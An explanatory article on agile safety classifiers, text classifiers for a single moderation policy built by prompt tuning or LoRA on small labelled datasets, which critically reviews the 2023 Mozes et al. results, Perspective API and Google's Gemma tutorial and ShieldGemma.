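# Agile classifiers: custom safety classifiers tuned on small datasets

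## What is an agile classifier, and how is one made?

An agile classifier is a text classifier for one content-safety policy, a written rule about which texts a platform or product prohibits, such as insults aimed at other commenters or medical advice from a shop's chatbot. The classifier scores how likely a text is to break that rule. A developer makes it by adjusting a small number of parameters in or around a pretrained language model, using tens to a few thousand labelled examples. "Agile" refers to how quickly the developer can rebuild the classifier when the rule changes, ideally within a day, by relabelling or adding some examples and training again.

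*Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach. All eight authors were at Google Research, and the first was also at University College London. One of them, Lucas Dixon, had earlier been chief scientist of Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, according to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021). Perspective is a very different kind of classifier that applies the same models to everyone's comments, and Mozes and colleagues wanted small forums to be able to do without it.

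### Different forums, different rules

Websites that host users' posts differ on what they take down. According to earlier research summarized in *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), each Reddit forum adapts its rules to its subject, and some norms apply across the site, while others apply only in a group of forums or a single one. The same comment can therefore break the rules in one place and be acceptable in another.

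Policies also change over time, though perhaps less than people who build classifiers assume. Mozes and colleagues say that policies change frequently and give COVID-19 as an example of a topic that required new rules. A change can be large. In the dataset of 50,000 notes presented in *Case as Judge* (2026), a new policy altered the labels of 10,000. But *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), which traces the rules of Reddit forums from 2011 to 2023, found that the typical forum adopts a rule against harassment early and rarely departs from it. That study sorts rules into seven broad regimes, so it could miss a forum rewording a rule or banning a new topic. Even so, differences between forums are a stronger argument for custom classifiers than changes over time.

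Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 as a free web service, took the opposite approach. A client sends it a piece of text and gets back a score between 0 and 1. The service covers 18 languages and, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Its main score measures toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make someone leave a discussion. Crowdworkers labelled the training comments without seeing the conversations around them. The service also scores text without the surrounding conversation, so a sentence gets the same score on a boxing forum as in a bereavement group.

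Clients can set their own threshold and choose other scores, such as insult or threat. Rieder and Skop describe a second family of scores trained on the moderation records of the New York Times, including one for how likely a comment is to be rejected. However, clients cannot change how any of the scores are defined.

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 people in the United States rate 107,620 comments, with five people rating each comment. Raters disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments, and only half of the participants agreed with Perspective about content it scored as 90% likely to be toxic. The 85% figure somewhat overstates the disagreement because the researchers deliberately drew more comments from the score ranges that had most divided raters in a pilot. They also found that giving each person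 their own threshold improved accuracy by 86% on average. This suggests that a good part of the disagreement was about how strict to be, which a forum can settle by choosing a threshold. It needs a new classifier when it wants to ban something different, such as condescension or one-sided answers.

Clients also could not control when the models changed. Jigsaw retrained them regularly but kept no public change log, and clients could not pin their work to one version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which rescoring a standard set of prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. In 2021, Rieder and Skop asked what would happen if Google stopped the project. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* now sets 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw attributes the closure to more capable AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and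 says its own mission is changing. It offers no direct help with migration.

### Prompt tuning

Mozes and colleagues built their classifiers with prompt tuning, a method from *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021). Prompt tuning is a form of parameter-efficient tuning, which adapts a pretrained model by training a very small set of parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. The trained parameters make up a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed in front of the input.

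A language model splits a text into n tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of e numbers for each one. These vectors form a matrix X with n rows and e columns. The developer adds k rows, called the soft prompt P, before the first row of X. The network processes the combined matrix [P; X], which has k + n rows, in the usual way and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

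For a training example the developer already knows the right label y, for instance "yes, this is a violation". The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. If the probability is 0.82 the loss is about 0.20; if it is 0.5 the loss is 0.69. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, works out how the loss would move if each number in P moved slightly. The training program then shifts those numbers in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Over all the examples i, it is looking for

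P* = argmin over P of Σᵢ −log Pr_θ(yᵢ | [P; Xᵢ])

where θ stands for the model's own weights. They affect every step of the calculation, but training never changes them.

An ordinary written prompt also puts vectors in front of the text, but each comes from the model's fixed vocabulary, while the vectors in a soft prompt need not correspond to any words. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to their trained vectors and found sensible clusters ("entirely", "completely", "totally"), but the vectors in sequence did not read as instructions. Moderators therefore can't check a soft prompt against a policy by reading it. They can only find out which rule it enforces by running it on texts whose correct labels are known.

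The 2023 paper used two Google models, T5 XXL (11 billion parameters) and PaLM 62B (62 billion). For most of its tasks, the soft prompt was 10 tokens long (k = 10). T5 XXL represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so its soft prompt has 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 trainable parameters, about 0.0004% of the model's size. PaLM 62B uses 8,192 numbers per token, so its soft prompt has 81,920. At four bytes per number, the T5 soft prompt takes up 160 kilobytes, compared with 42 gigabytes for a full copy of T5 XXL.

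Training so few numbers is often not enough on small models. Lester and colleagues tested T5 in five sizes on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Prompt tuning trailed full fine-tuning on the smaller models and caught up with it at 11 billion parameters. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of these methods, likewise reports that the two become comparable at around 10 billion. Both models in the 2023 agile classifiers paper are larger than that. Google's later tutorial, *Showcasing Agile Safety Classifiers with Gemma*, uses a smaller model and a different method, LoRA, which trains a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices.

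A soft prompt can change how a model behaves as well as how it classifies. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) uses one as a patch that a vendor sends to customers to fix a safety weakness in a model they already have.

### From the model's output to a score

A language model produces text, and a moderator needs a number. For the comment datasets, Mozes and colleagues followed each text with a question of the form "Is the text above hostile?" and looked only at how strongly the model favoured the answers "yes" and "no". Before a model's outputs become probabilities they are raw scores called logits. The softmax function turns the two logits into shares that add up to 1:

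score = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

Suppose the logit for "yes" is 2.0 and the logit for "no" is 0.5. Then e^2.0 is about 7.39, e^0.5 is about 1.65, and the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. Only the gap between the logits matters, so 5.0 and 3.5 would give the same score. The score ranks texts from least to most likely to violate the policy, and whoever runs the classifier picks the threshold above which a text is removed or queued for a human moderator.

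### The training recipe

Mozes and colleagues trained soft prompts on sets of 10, 20, 50, 80, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, drawn at random from larger datasets. Each set had equal numbers of violating and harmless examples, whatever the proportions in the source. They ran each experiment three times with different random draws and averaged the results.

Each vector in the soft prompt started as a copy of the embedding of a token picked at random from the model's 5,000 most frequent. Training then ran for 20 epochs, or passes through the examples, with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.1. After each epoch the researchers measured the loss on 500 validation examples, and they kept the version of the soft prompt with the lowest loss. A training run took between one and four hours.

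Someone also has to label the 500 validation examples, so a classifier "trained on 80 examples" used up to 580 labels in all. A small forum could use fewer validation examples, but it would then be choosing the final version of its classifier on noisier evidence.

The other is batch size, the number of examples the program processes before each update. It was 4 for PaLM 62B and 32 for T5 XXL. With 80 training examples, PaLM 62B got 20 updates an epoch and 400 in total. T5 XXL got only 50 or 60 in total, while Lester and colleagues had trained their T5 prompts for 30,000. Differences in training length are therefore part of any comparison between the two models at 80 examples.

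The paper's third group of tasks had different training settings and used a new dataset of 150 answers to controversial questions, labelled for qualities such as neutrality. The soft prompts had 5 vectors, and both models got 1,000 updates with a batch size of 16.

### Few-shot prompting and full fine-tuning

The obvious alternative is few-shot prompting, which requires no training. The model's input contains a few labelled examples as text, followed by the new comment and a request for a label. Mozes and colleagues tested this with 6 and 12 examples and found it sometimes very effective, but the results depended heavily on which examples they picked. They could not test it with 80 because that many would not fit into either model's input. Current models accept far longer inputs, which mostly removes this obstacle, but each call must still include all the examples, whereas a soft prompt adds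 10 positions to the input whether it was trained on 80 examples or 2,000.

Full fine-tuning instead changes every weight in the model. It was the usual method for safety classifiers before 2023, typically with BERT, an earlier and much smaller model, and it usually required thousands of labeled examples or more. A large model fine-tuned on a small dataset can overfit, meaning it learns quirks of those examples instead of the rule behind them. Mozes and colleagues mention seeing this but give no figures.

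Some independent evidence suggests that freezing the weights helps. Lester and colleagues trained T5 on questions about Wikipedia articles and then tested it on six other question sets. Prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning on four, by 12.5 points on textbook questions and by about a point or less on the other three, and lost by under two points on the other two. This support is mild, and because it comes from question answering with a large training set, it is weak evidence about moderation with 80 examples.

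Prompt tuning has a much clearer advantage in running costs. Full fine-tuning produces a separate 11-billion-parameter model for every policy, and someone has to store each one and keep it loaded. With prompt tuning, one loaded model can serve every policy because its weights stay the same. The server puts one soft prompt in front of a comment from a gardening forum and a different one in front of a comment from a school's homework chatbot. Lester and colleagues point out that the model can process both in the same batch. Replacing a policy means replacing a 160-kilobyte file. A forum still needs access to a server that runs a very large model and accepts vectors as well as text as input.

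### Measuring a classifier

Suppose a forum gets 1,000 comments and 50 of them violate its policy. The base rate, the share of comments that are violations, is 5%. A classifier flags 80 comments, of which 40 are violations. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that are violations, is 40/80 = 0.50. Its recall, the share of violations that it flags, is 40/50 = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.50 × 0.80 / (0.50 + 0.80), or about 0.62.

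If the same classifier is given 1,000 comments of which 500 are violations, it still catches 80% of the violations (400) and still wrongly flags about 4% of the harmless comments (now 21). Precision rises to 0.95 and F1 to 0.87, although the classifier hasn't changed. F1 scores from datasets with different base rates are therefore not comparable. Even flagging comments by coin toss earns an F1 of 0.50 when half of them are violations and 0.09 when 5% are.

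ROC-AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The first batch has 50 × 950 = 47,500 possible pairs of a violation and a harmless comment, and a ROC-AUC of 0.90 means that the violation scores higher in 42,750 of them. ROC-AUC needs no threshold and does not depend on the base rate. Because it ignores the base rate, a classifier can have a high ROC-AUC and still frustrate a moderator. With 19 harmless comments to every violation, even a small share of misranked harmless comments can fill the queue with false alarms. Mozes and colleagues report F1 for their chatbot-dialogue datasets and ROC-AUC for the other two groups. In their news-comment data, each label applies to between 2% and 8% of comments.

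The base rate also affects what a score means. Training on equal numbers of violations and harmless texts pushes the model towards scores that would be right if half of all comments were violations. Hartmann and colleagues make the same complaint about Perspective, whose scores Jigsaw normalised against an evenly split dataset. If the earlier comment's score of 0.82 is accurate for an even split, then by Bayes' rule the comment has only about a 19% chance of breaking the rule on a forum where 5% of comments are violations. Automatically removing comments with that score would be wrong about four times in five, so the forum needs to choose its threshold on a sample of its own traffic.

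## Did it match classifiers trained on far more data?

With 2,000 training examples, agile classifiers built on PaLM 62B, the larger of the two models that Mozes and colleagues tuned, beat fully trained BERT models on all ten tasks for which the paper gives a BERT score. With 80 examples, the number in the paper's abstract, they beat BERT on five tasks, tied on one and did worse on four. Classifiers built on the smaller T5 XXL mostly failed with 80 examples. BERT was also not the strongest classifier available for comparison, and getting 80 training examples takes more than 80 labels.

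### The fifteen tasks

Five tasks are about offensive messages in chat. For *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook paid crowdworkers to write messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger online. In the "standard" set, the workers could write any offensive message. In the "adversarial" set, they had to write offensive messages that an existing classifier failed to flag. The "multi-turn" set had the same requirement, but each message was a reply in a conversation. Each set has 24,000 training examples, with nine harmless messages for every offensive one. The harmless messages come from a separate collection of small talk between people getting to know each other. A classifier can therefore do well partly by recognising small talk, which probably makes these sets easier to classify than messages on a real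 forum.

The other two chat tasks use the Bot Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) data from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020). In these conversations, crowdworkers tried to get chatbots to say something offensive, and about 36% of the test messages are offensive. Mozes and colleagues kept only the last two messages of each conversation for one task (BAD-2) and the last four for the other (BAD-4).

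Seven tasks come from the Unhealthy Comment Corpus (Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues, *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*, 2020), which contains 44,355 comments from the website of the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail. At least three crowdworkers judged whether each comment belonged in a healthy conversation and whether it was hostile, antagonistic, dismissive, condescending, sarcastic or an unfair generalisation. Nithum Thain and Lucas Dixon helped create the corpus and later worked on the agile classifiers paper.

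The last three tasks use Neutral Responses, Mozes and colleagues' own set of 150 answers to controversial questions on 75 topics. One expert wrote the answers. That expert and two others then judged whether each answer covered several perspectives, was neutral and explained the matter well.

The table gives F1 for the five chat tasks and ROC-AUC for the others, as Mozes and colleagues report them. The few-shot column is for PaLM 62B with 6 or 12 examples.

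| Task | BERT, full data | PaLM few-shot | T5 XXL, 80 | T5 XXL, 2,000 | PaLM 62B, 80 | PaLM 62B, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: standard | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Chat: adversarial | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Chat: multi-turn | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Chat: BAD-2 | – | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Chat: BAD-4 | – | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
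| Comments: antagonistic | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Comments: condescending | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Comments: dismissive | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Comments: generalisation | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Comments: hostile | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Comments: sarcastic | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
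| Comments: unhealthy | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Answers: several perspectives | – | 0.84 | 0.94 | – | 0.94 | – |
| Answers: neutral | – | 0.87 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 | – |
| Answers: well explained | – | 0.87 | 0.76 | – | 0.88 | – |

At 80 examples, PaLM 62B beat BERT by the most on sarcasm and trailed it by the most on dismissiveness. Several of the other gaps are only one or two points, and each score averages three runs, so the count of five wins and four losses could easily have been slightly different.

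In the table, prompt tuning scores clearly above 0.9 on two of the ten ROC-AUC tasks, both from the 150-answer dataset. The seven comment tasks reach between 0.77 and 0.90 even with 2,000 examples, and the chat tasks have only F1 scores. These results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that prompt tuning gives a ROC-AUC above 0.9 "across all domains we studied".

### Why T5 XXL failed with 80 examples

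T5 XXL's F1 of 0.18 is what a classifier earns by calling every message offensive. One message in ten is offensive, so its precision is 0.10, and its recall is 1 because it misses nothing:

F1 = 2 × 0.10 × 1.00 / (0.10 + 1.00) ≈ 0.18

A footnote in the paper gives the opposite explanation, that T5 XXL labelled too many messages safe because safe was the majority class. But T5 XXL scored 0.18, 0.18 and 0.19 on three datasets with the same base rate, which fits flagging nearly everything much better. A classifier that labelled everything safe would have an F1 of 0, and one that caught a few offensive messages could score 0.18 only by coincidence. The footnote also gives 0.50 as the F1 of a random classifier, which is right only for an evenly split dataset.

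Mozes and colleagues conclude that larger models need far fewer examples. That may be right, but on the chat and comment tasks, T5 XXL's training with 80 examples was also very short, at 60 updates or fewer. On Neutral Responses, it got 1,000 updates and equalled PaLM 62B on two of the three qualities. Mozes and colleagues suggest that this dataset was easier or better labelled. The longer training may also explain the result, but they did not test it separately.

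It cannot be the full explanation, because T5 XXL still did badly on all three conversation datasets with 2,000 examples and about 1,250 updates. A classifier that labeled every message offensive would score an F1 of about 0.53 on BAD, if 36% of the test messages are offensive, as in the original data. T5 XXL scored 0.20 and 0.44, and few-shot PaLM scored 0.54, barely above that baseline.

### How many labels do 80 examples take?

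In the chat and comment experiments, the 500 validation examples bring the count to as many as 580 labels. BERT had validation data too, so the fair comparison for each of the three older chat sets is 27,000 labels against 580, or about 47 to 1. With only training examples counted, the ratio would be 300 to 1 (24,000 against 80). But Dinan and colleagues also trained their BERT models on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which the 24,000 doesn't include.

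Finding the violations adds even more uncounted labelling. Half of the 80 examples were unfair generalisations, compared with only 2.1% of the training comments in the Unhealthy Comment Corpus. Someone labelling comments at random would have to read about 40 / 0.021 ≈ 1,900 of them to find 40 violations. Adding 500 random comments for validation brings the total to about 2,400. BERT's training set had roughly 35,500 comments, which is about 15 times that total and more than 400 times the 80 examples alone.

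That is still a large saving, and PaLM 62B beat BERT on this label, 0.81 to 0.74. Price and colleagues report that their crowdworkers took 12 to 13 seconds to answer all the questions about each comment. At that speed, one person could review 1,900 comments in under seven hours. A forum that keeps a record of the comments it has removed might not need to search at all.

For rare violations, the reduction in data mostly disappears at 2,000 examples. An even split needs 1,000 violations, but the whole training set contains only 752 unfair generalisations and 923 hostile comments. The 2,000-example sets for those two labels must have repeated some violations or included fewer than 1,000. PaLM 62B could therefore have seen nearly every violation that BERT saw, but tens of thousands fewer harmless comments. The 2,000-example results are the paper's best, but they are weak evidence that a small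 labelling effort is enough for rare violations.

### Was BERT a fair opponent?

The comparison changes both the model and the amount of data. PaLM 62B is more than 500 times the size of the BERT model and was pretrained on far more text. (The paper's claim of up to 1,300 times fewer parameters counts only the parameters that training changes.) Mozes and colleagues did not train BERT on 80 examples or tune PaLM 62B on a full dataset, so the results show that a very large model with a little data can compete with a small model with a lot, but not how much of this is due to prompt tuning.

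Few-shot prompting is a partial control, since it uses the same PaLM model without training. With 6 or 12 examples, it beat BERT on four of the ten tasks, tied on two and lost on four, almost the same record as prompt tuning with 80 examples. Much of prompt tuning's success against BERT therefore seems to come from PaLM itself. Prompt tuning still beat few-shot prompting on 12 of the 15 tasks, by as much as 15 points on the multi-turn set, but it also had more examples to learn from, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

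The paper labels the BERT scores "previous SOTA" (state of the art), but better classifiers for the chat data already existed. In 2020, Xu and colleagues, whose BAD data the paper uses, published results for a classifier with 622 million parameters, about a hundredth of PaLM 62B's size. It scored 0.95 on the standard set and 0.86 on the adversarial set. PaLM 62B tuned on 80 examples scores 0.08 or 0.09 lower on both. Tuned on 2,000, it matches the older classifier on the standard set and scores higher on the adversarial set, 0.91 to 0.86.

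The paper gives no earlier score for BAD. A version of the 2020 classifier that also trained on BAD's 69,000 training messages reached 0.81, while PaLM 62B with 2,000 examples reached 0.68 and 0.70. The gap is large but not exact, because the two teams may have cut the conversations differently. On all the chat data where a comparison is possible, 80 examples were not enough to match the 2020 classifier.

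The adversarial set was also unusually hard for BERT. Its offensive messages were included because earlier BERT classifiers had misclassified them as safe, and the BERT baseline is the next model in that series. Nobody selected messages that PaLM 62B or T5 XXL would miss, which may explain part of their lead on this set.

For the same reason, a high score on the adversarial set does not mean that a classifier can withstand attack. An attacker would try messages against the agile classifier until one got through, and the paper does not test this. When Dinan and colleagues built the dataset, they started with a BERT classifier that had an F1 of 0.83 on Wikipedia comments. Crowdworkers, who had two tries at each point, still scored an average of 4.56 points out of 5 for getting past it. They mostly avoided swearing and used negation, figures of speech and references that required knowledge of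 the world.

### Comparisons with people and with Perspective

With 80 examples, PaLM 62B also beat the "human agreement" score on all seven comment tasks. That score is the ROC-AUC of individual crowdworkers' answers, measured against the crowd's labels. It is easy to beat, partly because the workers gave yes-or-no answers while the classifier gives graded scores. For yes-or-no answers, ROC-AUC is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of harmless comments passed. A worker who catches half of the violations and wrongly flags 4% of harmless comments gets (0.50 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.73, close to the human scores of 0.62 to 0.76 in the paper. A classifier that makes the same decisions as this worker at one threshold can still have a higher ROC-AUC, because its graded scores can also rank violations above harmless comments on each side of that threshold.

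On Neutral Responses, the bias instead favors the human experts. Mozes and colleagues compared each expert with a majority vote of three experts that included the expert's own vote. They acknowledge that this inflates the human score. The paper also gives two sets of human scores for this dataset: 0.94, 0.95 and 0.90 in the results table, and 0.965, 0.960 and 0.876 in the description of the data. PaLM 62B's scores of 0.94, 0.96 and 0.88 are about level with both. Training used 80 of the 150 answers, which left at most 70 for testing, too few for differences of two or three points to mean much.

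The researchers favored Perspective in the comparison by trying eight of its scores, such as toxicity and insult, at ten thresholds from 0.0 to 0.9, and keeping the best of the 80 combinations for each test set. A forum could not do this, because it would need to know the right answers first. PaLM 62B still beat Perspective on both BAD tasks with 50 training examples. But Perspective had no examples of the policy it was being judged on, so the result mostly supports using custom classifiers over general ones. It is weaker evidence that prompt tuning is the best way to build them.

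### Two further tests

*JUAGE at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Sorensen, Korre and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on data that other people had collected, in a SemEval competition on detecting sexism in English posts. The paper shares three authors with the agile classifiers paper: Tomanek, Thain and Dixon. The team tuned soft prompts of five vectors on a version of PaLM 62B already trained to follow instructions. A combination of six such classifiers came first at sorting sexist posts into four categories and seventh at sorting them into eleven.

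The team's classifiers placed first, but their average F1 across the four categories was only about 0.73, calculated from the team's published counts. They labelled 124 of 333 "animosity" posts as "derogation", a distinction that the human annotators also found difficult.

On the simpler question of whether a post was sexist at all, the team entered a group of BERT models, which scored 0.817 and came 58th of 84. A single prompt-tuned PaLM classifier later scored 0.884, above the winner's 0.875, but the team did most of that work after the deadline. Sorensen and colleagues say they had not searched much for good BERT settings, so the winner's score is a better benchmark than their own BERT score. The competition results support the claim that prompt tuning a very large model can produce strong classifiers. They are not evidence about tiny datasets, because the team used the competition's full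 training set and reported no run with 80 examples.

A study without Google authors is less encouraging about small datasets, though it used much smaller models. In *You Only Prompt Once*, He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023) tuned soft prompts on versions of T5 and GPT-2 with under a billion parameters each. They made half the texts in every dataset toxic, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.667. With all the training data, T5-Base averaged an F1 of 0.805 on five datasets, compared with 0.690 for Perspective at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

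They then cut the training data to 500 examples for four of the datasets. The last column shows Perspective's results at the best threshold for each dataset.

| Dataset | T5-Base, all data | T5-Base, 500 examples | Perspective, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.731 | 0.666 | 0.714 |
| HateCheck | 0.841 | 0.897 | 0.790 |
| SBIC | 0.844 | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| MHS | 0.775 | 0.694 | 0.790 |

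He and colleagues describe the 500-example results as comparable to or better than the baselines. Against Perspective at its best threshold, T5-Base did better on one dataset, tied on one and did worse on two. On HateXplain its F1 was no better than flagging every example would give, although its accuracy of 63% shows it had learned something. T5-Large, the biggest T5 model in the study, did worse than T5-Base on all four datasets, so a larger model does not always need fewer examples.

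The study also tested whether a soft prompt trained on one dataset works on another. In 17 of 20 pairings, the F1 on the new dataset was below 0.667, the score for flagging everything. Datasets labeled for toxicity or hate evidently use different standards for what counts, so a forum would need to test another forum's soft prompt before relying on it.

He and colleagues also ran a comparison that the agile classifiers paper lacks, training the same model on the same small dataset in two ways. On 586 tweets about the 2020 US election, prompt tuning T5-Small reached 71% accuracy in 6 minutes, while fine-tuning the whole model reached at best 62% in 100 minutes. This favours prompt tuning, but the test set had only 118 tweets, so the difference is about 11 tweets.

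## What did Google release for Gemma, and how good is it?

In February 2024, Google published a tutorial for building an agile classifier with Gemma, its family of small open models. The tutorial cites Mozes and colleagues, who used prompt tuning on models of 11 and 62 billion parameters, but it uses LoRA on a model of about 2 billion. With 200 training comments, the resulting hate-speech classifier roughly matched older classifiers trained on about 900. With 800, it probably outperformed them. The evidence does not support Google's claim that 200 examples put it slightly above the best score on the leaderboard.

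### The toolkit and ShieldGemma

The first Gemma models had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters (*Gemma* technical report, 2024). They came with the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, a collection of guidance and software for developers building products on open models. In its *Gemma* launch post, Google promised that the toolkit would include a way to build safety classifiers "with minimal examples", which was the agile classifier. In July 2024 Google still recommended both prompt tuning and LoRA for policies that no ready-made classifier covered, although the toolkit's tutorial used only LoRA.

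Google's *Agile Classifiers* page, as of October 2026, is much shorter. It recommends tuning Gemma or a similar model to the developer's own policy, links to the tutorial and repeats the 2024 scores. The tutorial still uses a first-generation Gemma model, although Google released the fourth generation in April 2026 (*Gemma 4*, 2026).

The main alternative in the toolkit is ShieldGemma, a set of ready-made classifiers. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, July 2024) introduced it as a complement to the method for building custom ones. ShieldGemma covers four kinds of harm that Google chose in advance: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. It has no category for a developer who wants to stop a shop's chatbot from giving medical advice.

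ShieldGemma needed far more labelling than the tutorial's classifier. According to *ShieldGemma* (2024), the team used a language model to write most of the texts and had three people label each of 15,000 examples. The team then fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 10,500 of those examples. On ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot prompts, the three sizes scored F1s of 0.70, 0.69 and 0.73, each at its best threshold. The comparison included GPT-4 and several other ready-made classifiers but no agile classifier, so it is little help to a developer choosing between ShieldGemma and an agile classifier.

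Google's *ShieldGemma* documentation also invites developers to fine-tune the models for their own purposes, so the choice is less strict than it looks. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a later version for images, accepts a user-written policy, but Google tuned it for only three kinds of harm.

### How LoRA works

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large grids of numbers called weight matrices. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft left each matrix W alone and added a correction made from two much thinner matrices:

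W becomes W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank of the correction. Training changes only A and B. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank of 4, A and B each contain 2,048 × 4 = 8,192 numbers, so training adjusts 16,384 numbers instead of about 4.2 million, or 0.4% as many.

A reduces an input of 2,048 numbers to four, and B expands those four back to 2,048. The layer adds this correction to its usual output. B starts out full of zeros, so the correction is zero at first and the model begins training with its behaviour unchanged.

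One of these corrections is less than half the size of T5 XXL's soft prompt, but a model has many matrices to correct. LoRA also changes the calculations inside the network, while a soft prompt changes only its input. This probably makes LoRA the better choice for a small model. Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning trailed full fine-tuning on small models, whereas Hu and colleagues matched full fine-tuning with LoRA on models of 125 million and 355 million parameters. Their tasks came with thousands of training examples, however, so these results are weak evidence about training on 200.

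A developer can add BA to W once and store the sum. The classifier then runs exactly as fast as the original model, but the stored model enforces only one policy. A server can instead keep the corrections separate and switch between them, though Hu and colleagues note that this is somewhat slower.

### The tutorial, step by step

The training data is ETHOS, which contains 998 comments from YouTube and Reddit. Mollas, Chrysopoulou and colleagues (2020) built it to be small, with roughly as much hate speech as harmless text. They took comments from a platform where volunteers report hate speech and from Reddit forums known for it, then mostly picked ones that an early classifier had scored between 0.4 and 0.6. About five crowdworkers judged each comment, and their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.81. For each comment, the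 dataset includes the share of workers who called it hateful.

Google's code turns that share into a yes-or-no label, shuffles the comments, and uses the first 800 for training and the other 198 for testing. It then puts each comment into a template with an instruction to classify the text as "Positive" or "Negative". Separator marks divide the instruction, the comment and the space for the answer. Google recommends them because line breaks inside a comment can otherwise confuse the model.

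In this template, "Negative" means hateful, but the instruction doesn't mention hate. It reads like a request to judge whether a comment is cheerful or gloomy, so the model has to learn the policy from the labels. Mozes and colleagues had used a question that named the quality they were looking for.

The code scores a comment by comparing the model's logits for the two label words, much as the 2023 paper did with "yes" and "no". It classifies the comment as hateful if "Negative" is the more likely word, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5.

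Training uses LoRA at rank 4, two comments at a time, for four epochs. The 1,600 updates took about 22 minutes on Colab, Google's online service for running code. The code trains the model to predict every token of the filled-in template, including the instruction and the comment, whereas Mozes and colleagues trained only on the label. The logged "accuracy", which rises from 0.59 to 0.72, is therefore the share of template tokens predicted correctly, not the share of comments classified correctly.

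The last step is to score the 198 test comments. Google also tried smaller training sets and longer training. Each table cell gives F1, then ROC-AUC.

| Training comments | 4 epochs | 6 epochs | 8 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.79 / 0.81 |
| 400 | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.85 |
| 800 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.87 |

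Google advertises an F1 of 0.80 and a ROC-AUC of 0.78 for 200 examples, and 0.84 and 0.88 for 800. The 200-example scores come from the six-epoch run, which had the highest F1 of the four runs. Training on 200 comments for four epochs, as the tutorial's code does, gave an F1 of 0.78. The tutorial has no validation set, so the runs were compared on the test comments, and picking the best one makes the result look slightly better than it is.

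Training on 800 comments instead of 200 raised ROC-AUC by 4 to 9 points at every length of training compared. Google gives no score for Gemma without training, or with a few examples in the prompt, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.80 came from the 200 labels and how much from what Gemma could already do.

### Did it beat the leaderboard?

Google's claim refers to a public leaderboard on 15 February 2024. *Hate speech detection using static BERT embeddings* (Rajput, Punn and colleagues, 2021) had the top ETHOS entry, a network that used word vectors taken from BERT and had an F1 of 0.797. Gemma's 0.80 is rounded, so its exact score could be higher or lower than that. A revised version of the ETHOS paper had already reported 0.799 for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT.

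The scores also rest on different definitions of a hateful comment. Mollas and colleagues call a comment hateful if at least half of the workers said so, and Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, applies the same rule when it loads the file. This gives 433 hateful comments and 565 harmless ones. Google's code calls a comment hateful if its share of hateful votes reaches the dataset's median. That median must be below 0.5, because more than half of the comments have a share below 0.5. At least 499 comments reach the median, so the tutorial labels as hateful at least 66 comments that most of the workers thought were not.

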